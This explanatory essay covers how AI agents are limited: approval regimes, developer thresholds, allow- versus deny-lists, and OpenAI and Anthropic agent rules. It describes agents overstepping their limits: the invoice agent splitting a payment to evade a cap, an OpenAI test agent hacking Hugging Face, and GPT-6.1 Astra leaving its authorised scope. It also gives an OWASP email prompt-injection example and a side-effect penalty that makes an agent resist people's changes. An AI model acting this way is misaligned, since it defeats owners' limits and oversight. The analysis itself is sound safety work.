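Supervision after approval would also need money and staff. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies that the FDA attached to drugs it approved in 2008. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no government has nearly that many people supervising AI developers.

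Learning by experience works only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Someone who expects the first serious accident to be a catastrophe will want models to need approval even before the evidence is good, and will have to accept that officials will often refuse safe ones.

### The limits developers set for themselves

Without an approval law, the main AI developers have written their own rules. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. These capability thresholds can therefore work as a restrictive default that the company imposes on itself.

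A model can cross a risk threshold and still be released. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its policy. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This is close to the restricted approval that Anderljung and colleagues describe, except that OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

Companies can also change these rules whenever they like. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and, according to the news outlet Semafor, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Gan's model of an AI race shows why a company might not want to slow down alone. If the best AI model usually leads for about seven weeks, a company may seldom consider its lead large enough to pause. Companies would then be least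 likely to pause when competition was closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

Developers sometimes halt training or withhold a model voluntarily. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and it later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The company could act at once, and it had better information than any outside official. But nobody outside the company could have forced it to act or checked whether other models should also have been held back.

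In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. This would add a check at the stage where Salvador wants one, and developers would have to explain why continuing was safe, instead of others having to show that it was not. How much this protects people depends on who must accept the safety case. A company reviewing its own could approve a weak one to avoid being overtaken by a rival. An outside board would not have that motive, but it would need the expertise to find flaws and the legal power to stop the run.

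## Should an AI agent do only what it has been permitted to do?

Laws and company policies settle whether a developer may release an AI agent. Once the agent is at work, the person using it still has to decide what it may do without asking, and she can choose either default. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to clear the firm's unpaid supplier invoices by Friday. She could give it a list of prohibitions:

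- Do not make a payment of more than $5,000.
- Do not delete financial records.
- Do not send staff records outside the firm.

Or she could give it a list of permissions:

- Open the invoices folder and match each invoice to an order.
- Pay an invoice from an existing supplier through the firm's bank, once and in full, if it is for no more than $5,000.
- Write to the accounts manager.

Under either list, the agent pays an $800 invoice for printer paper. If it finds a builder's invoice for $12,000, an agent with the prohibitions could pay it in three instalments of $4,000, because no rule forbids instalments. An agent with the permissions has to leave the invoice unpaid and write to the accounts manager. It would also have to stop at a $90 invoice from a supplier that now takes payment only through its website. The agent with the prohibitions could pay that invoice in a minute.

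People who learn only prohibitions tend to infer that everything else is allowed, as in the experiment with the barns. The first agent's reading of its instructions is therefore natural, but the owner never thought of instalments.

### Barred from one route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. A capable agent searches for the plan that best achieves its goal. If somebody forbids that plan, the agent searches again and often finds a close variation, because whatever made the first plan attractive still applies.

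Suppose the invoice agent scores its plans by how well they clear the backlog by Friday:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Pay the builder $12,000 at once | 100 |
| Pay three instalments of $4,000 | 99 |
| Ask the builder to send three smaller invoices instead | 97 |
| Pay the builder through another supplier | 90 |
| Ask the accounts manager, who is away until Monday | 60 |

The owner's limit rules out the first plan. If she notices the instalments and bans those too, the agent moves to the third plan. Even without ill will, it will ask the manager only after the owner has banned every plan that scores above 60, including any she has not imagined.

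Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that tries to make people happy by giving them heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, it will probably find another chemical or trick that has much the same effect. He expects this problem when an agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, when the possible actions are too varied for anyone to describe all those similar to a banned one, and when nobody has given the agent a complete account of what people value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses would work, since a programmer can check all nine squares. Companies that obey only the letter of the law meet Yudkowsky's conditions, as vape makers did when they replaced nicotine with 6-methylnicotine.

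Adding bans to a list may also stop an agent's bad behaviour only until the agent becomes capable enough to consider plans the list doesn't cover. Tests on a weak agent are therefore poor evidence about a stronger one.

Modern language models weaken part of this argument. An agent that understands why the owner limited payments will see that paying in instalments defeats the limit's purpose, and Yudkowsky accepts that an agent with a complete grasp of what people value would need only one instruction. But an agent can understand a rule and still break it. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that during testing an agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as a case of advanced models breaking rules or bypassing safeguards in pursuit of a goal.

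Yudkowsky concludes that designers should restrict an AI to approved strategies within conservative categories. The alternative is to let it use any plan it can think of that isn't forbidden, and the range of such plans keeps growing.

### Listing permitted effects

An agent in a house or office could take too many actions for anyone to list the acceptable ones. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed listing acceptable effects instead. He started from a familiar test case in which a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Turner's agent receives a penalty for changing any object, unless that kind of change is on its allowlist.

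The agent assigns probabilities to what each object might be. Before it acts, it might give an object a 99% chance of being a vase and a 1% chance of being a heap of shards. If those chances are 2% and 98% afterwards, 97 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty is proportional to that shift. People can build the list of permitted changes by showing the agent videos of acceptable ones. Each entry has a direction, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one.

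Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the agent with the list finished every world without a side effect. The test was favourable because the simulation had already divided the world into objects of known kinds. The method depends on an agent being able to make those divisions itself in a real room, and on its categories covering nearly all bad side effects at least indirectly.

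Turner named many of the weaknesses himself. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive wipes the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. Damage that happens slowly enough may look like sensor noise. If the agent comes to see a tiled floor as many separate tiles, it may stop counting their removal as a change.

A more serious problem is that the agent is penalised for changes no matter who causes them, so it has a reason to stop people from changing things too. Turner called this "clinginess" and thought that such an agent might put objects into protective storage before starting its task. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, the researcher Abram Demski considered this the most damning flaw, because adding a safeguard to an AI that already has the right aims should not give it wrong ones. Another commenter suggested penalising only changes that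 would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that people react to what an agent does, and the agent would still be penalised for the changes they made in response.

Some goals, such as making money or winning a war, cannot be achieved without many side effects. A commenter argued that an agent would need a detailed understanding of its user's values to pursue such goals safely, and would then not need a separate rule about side effects. Turner defended his proposal as a backup safeguard for designers who are unsure whether they have given an agent the right aims. That is a reasonable use, but the magnet example shows that such a safeguard protects only what its categories describe.

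The list would also need to grow, because a fixed list could leave people with a tolerable but disappointing world. Turner suggested that the agent could propose additions. It should be indifferent to whether people accept them, because an agent that wanted approval would have a reason to manipulate the people deciding.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs no list. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, and it works as follows:

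1. The agent keeps many models of how the world works and updates the probability of each from experience.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%.
3. It scores each plan by the reward it would expect in the worst of those models, and prefers the plan with the highest score.
4. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat its own best score by more than a random margin, or if that score is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

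Suppose the invoice agent can pay through a supplier's new website or through the firm's bank. It has three models, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. Using the website is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second, but nothing in the third, where the site is a fraud. Using the bank is worth 0.6 in all three. At β = 95%, the agent considers only the first two models, scores the website at 0.8 and uses it. At β = 97%, it also has to consider the third, so it scores the website at zero and uses the bank.

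Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs, after which every reward is zero. Until then, no evidence can tell this model from the truth. While the agent takes the model into account, any plan that causes E scores zero, so the agent does something else or turns to the mentor. If w is the probability the agent gave this model at the start, the chance that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

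1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

For a model that starts with a probability of one in a million, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, since the formula gives a negative number. A 99% guarantee would need a β of 99.999999%. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision can improve the guarantee, because evidence eliminates false models and leaves more probability for the rest.

This result is attractive because designers need not describe the disaster they fear, or even be able to recognise it at once. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to favour the action worth 1.

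The proofs assume that one of the agent's models of the world is correct, and that one of its models of the mentor is too. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and the guarantee covers a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it. The results don't specify how long "eventually" might be. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are feasible only for a very simple set of models, so an office could not use this agent, though it may inspire practical approximations.

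Precedent is also a poor guide to value, and relying on it can lead to false rejections. The theorem applies to good events as much as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to cure a disease unless its mentor took the decisive step.

### What a list of permissions misses

An agent can combine permitted steps into something nobody permitted. Suppose the owner lets the agent read staff records to check expense claims, and also lets it email suppliers. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent email the staff records to a supplier. With 50 permitted actions, there are 50² = 2,500 sequences of two and 125,000 of three, so nobody can check them all. Likewise, if Turner's list permits turning a tree into logs and logs into ash, it also permits turning the tree into ash.

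Rules about a whole task can block some combinations of actions. For example, a limit on the total paid to any one supplier would stop the builder's instalments, however the agent divided them.

An entry can also be too broad. Permission to "send an email" covers both booking a lunch and submitting the owner's resignation. Narrower entries are safer but make the list longer. Computer administrators face the same trade-off when they decide whether to approve every program from one publisher.

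Ordinary work will need steps that nobody put on the list of permitted actions, however long it is. One supplier sends a photograph of a handwritten bill, another has changed its name, and a third wants a tax form before it will accept payment. A human clerk would handle all three in a morning, but an agent confined to its list has to abandon these invoices or ask somebody.

### The cost of asking

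If a task takes 200 steps and the list covers 95% of them, the agent has to ask permission ten times. If a company runs a thousand agents and each does ten such tasks a day, its staff receive 100,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take 104 people working eight hours without a break. At five minutes each, it would take about 1,042 people, which is more than the number of agents.

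| Steps covered | Requests per task | Requests per day | Tasks finished without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 20,000 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 2,000 | 82% |

The last column assumes that the unlisted steps occur at random. Better coverage helps a lot, but the last few steps are the hardest to list because they are unusual.

An agent's requests for permission protect people only if somebody considers them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the company receives 100 harmful requests a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 20% let 80 through.

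The evidence on how carefully people review an agent's requests is mostly indirect. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who nearly always clicks yes has little reason to study the next one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which works only if they can see a bad step in time to stop it.

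Older research on browser warnings suggests that people can still pay attention. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but Firefox users clicked past only a third. Users of both browsers clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. How often people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its subject and design. Neither the browser figures nor Anthropic's show how many harmful agent requests a reviewer would catch.

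### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. In September 2025 it added principles for agents that act in the world, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Under the version published that October, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an agent and its user must share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", which covers:

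- the intermediate goals it may pursue
- the side effects it may cause, such as spending money or using private data
- the points at which it must stop and ask.

The agent may not go beyond its permitted scope, even if that would help the user. It may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or start further agents unless somebody with authority has explicitly allowed it.

Inside the scope, the default is much more permissive. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Once the traveller agrees, the agent can choose the flights and the hotel by itself. A product's design can also set the scope, for example through a setting that lets a programming agent apply its changes automatically. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published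 in March 2026, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

OpenAI chose the opposite default for conversation. Under the 2025 version, a model should never refuse a request unless its instructions require it to. It can therefore answer a question that no rule mentions, but an agent needs at least implied agreement before it sends an email. The stricter default for agents makes sense because a user can't take back a sent email the way they can ignore a bad answer.

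OpenAI also asks for more caution when an action is hard to undo. For example, if a user wants to delete old promotional emails, the agent should suggest archiving them and show her the newsletters it plans to cancel. Before an irreversible step, it may need to make a backup or do a trial run. Even if it suspects it is in a test, it should assume that its actions have real effects unless it has been told otherwise.

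The revision of 29 October 2026 puts more weight on what people mean. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent whose user wants it to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. When the agent learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, it may not invent a death in the family. It must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. Both examples rely on the agent's judgement to prevent the nearest unblocked strategy, because nobody could list every lie or every suspicious invoice.

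The revision also made the control of side effects a "user-level" principle and clarified the guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It had been a root-level rule, which users cannot override. Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, although he reports an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference. That assessment has some merit, since users could already authorise side effects by agreeing to a wider scope.

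Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers good values to detailed rules. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic still wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that those people would prohibit if asked. This test covers actions that nobody has listed, but the agent has to guess what people would say without asking them.

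Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, for instance by asking a question and working on something else in the meantime. But Anthropic thinks pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive step. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ more over how to describe an agent's limits than over what the agent should do before deleting a database.

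Both companies also treat inaction as a fallback. OpenAI tells a model to do nothing if two of its root-level rules conflict, and Anthropic notes that Claude can always satisfy its absolute prohibitions by refusing. This follows von Wright's weaker form of the restrictive maxim, which requires permission to act but not to refrain. But an agent that stops in the middle of a task can do damage. If it has deleted a firm's old customer records and not yet saved the new ones, the firm has neither. OpenAI therefore asks agents to plan for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps.

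### Limits outside the model

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A month earlier, OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

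An agent's user can apply least privilege to it, as administrators do to other programs, so that some limits hold even if the agent misbehaves. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, warns against giving AI systems more functions, permissions or freedom to act than they need. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises incoming email but can also send messages. An attacker could email it hidden instructions to search the inbox and forward private information. OWASP recommends a tool that can only read mail, an account with read-only access, and a person who reviews and sends any message the assistant drafts.

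The owner of the small firm could similarly give her agent a bank account that rejects payments above $5,000 and allows no more than $5,000 a month to any one supplier. The bank would refuse the builder's second instalment even if the agent disagreed with the rule. If the agent had no access to staff records, it could not email them.

The agent will still sometimes need more access than it has, such as to pay through a supplier's website. If the owner grants that access and forgets to withdraw it, the agent will collect permissions as employees do when they change jobs within a company. OpenAI's 2025 rules deal with this by requiring every scope to have a time limit, after which the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new one.
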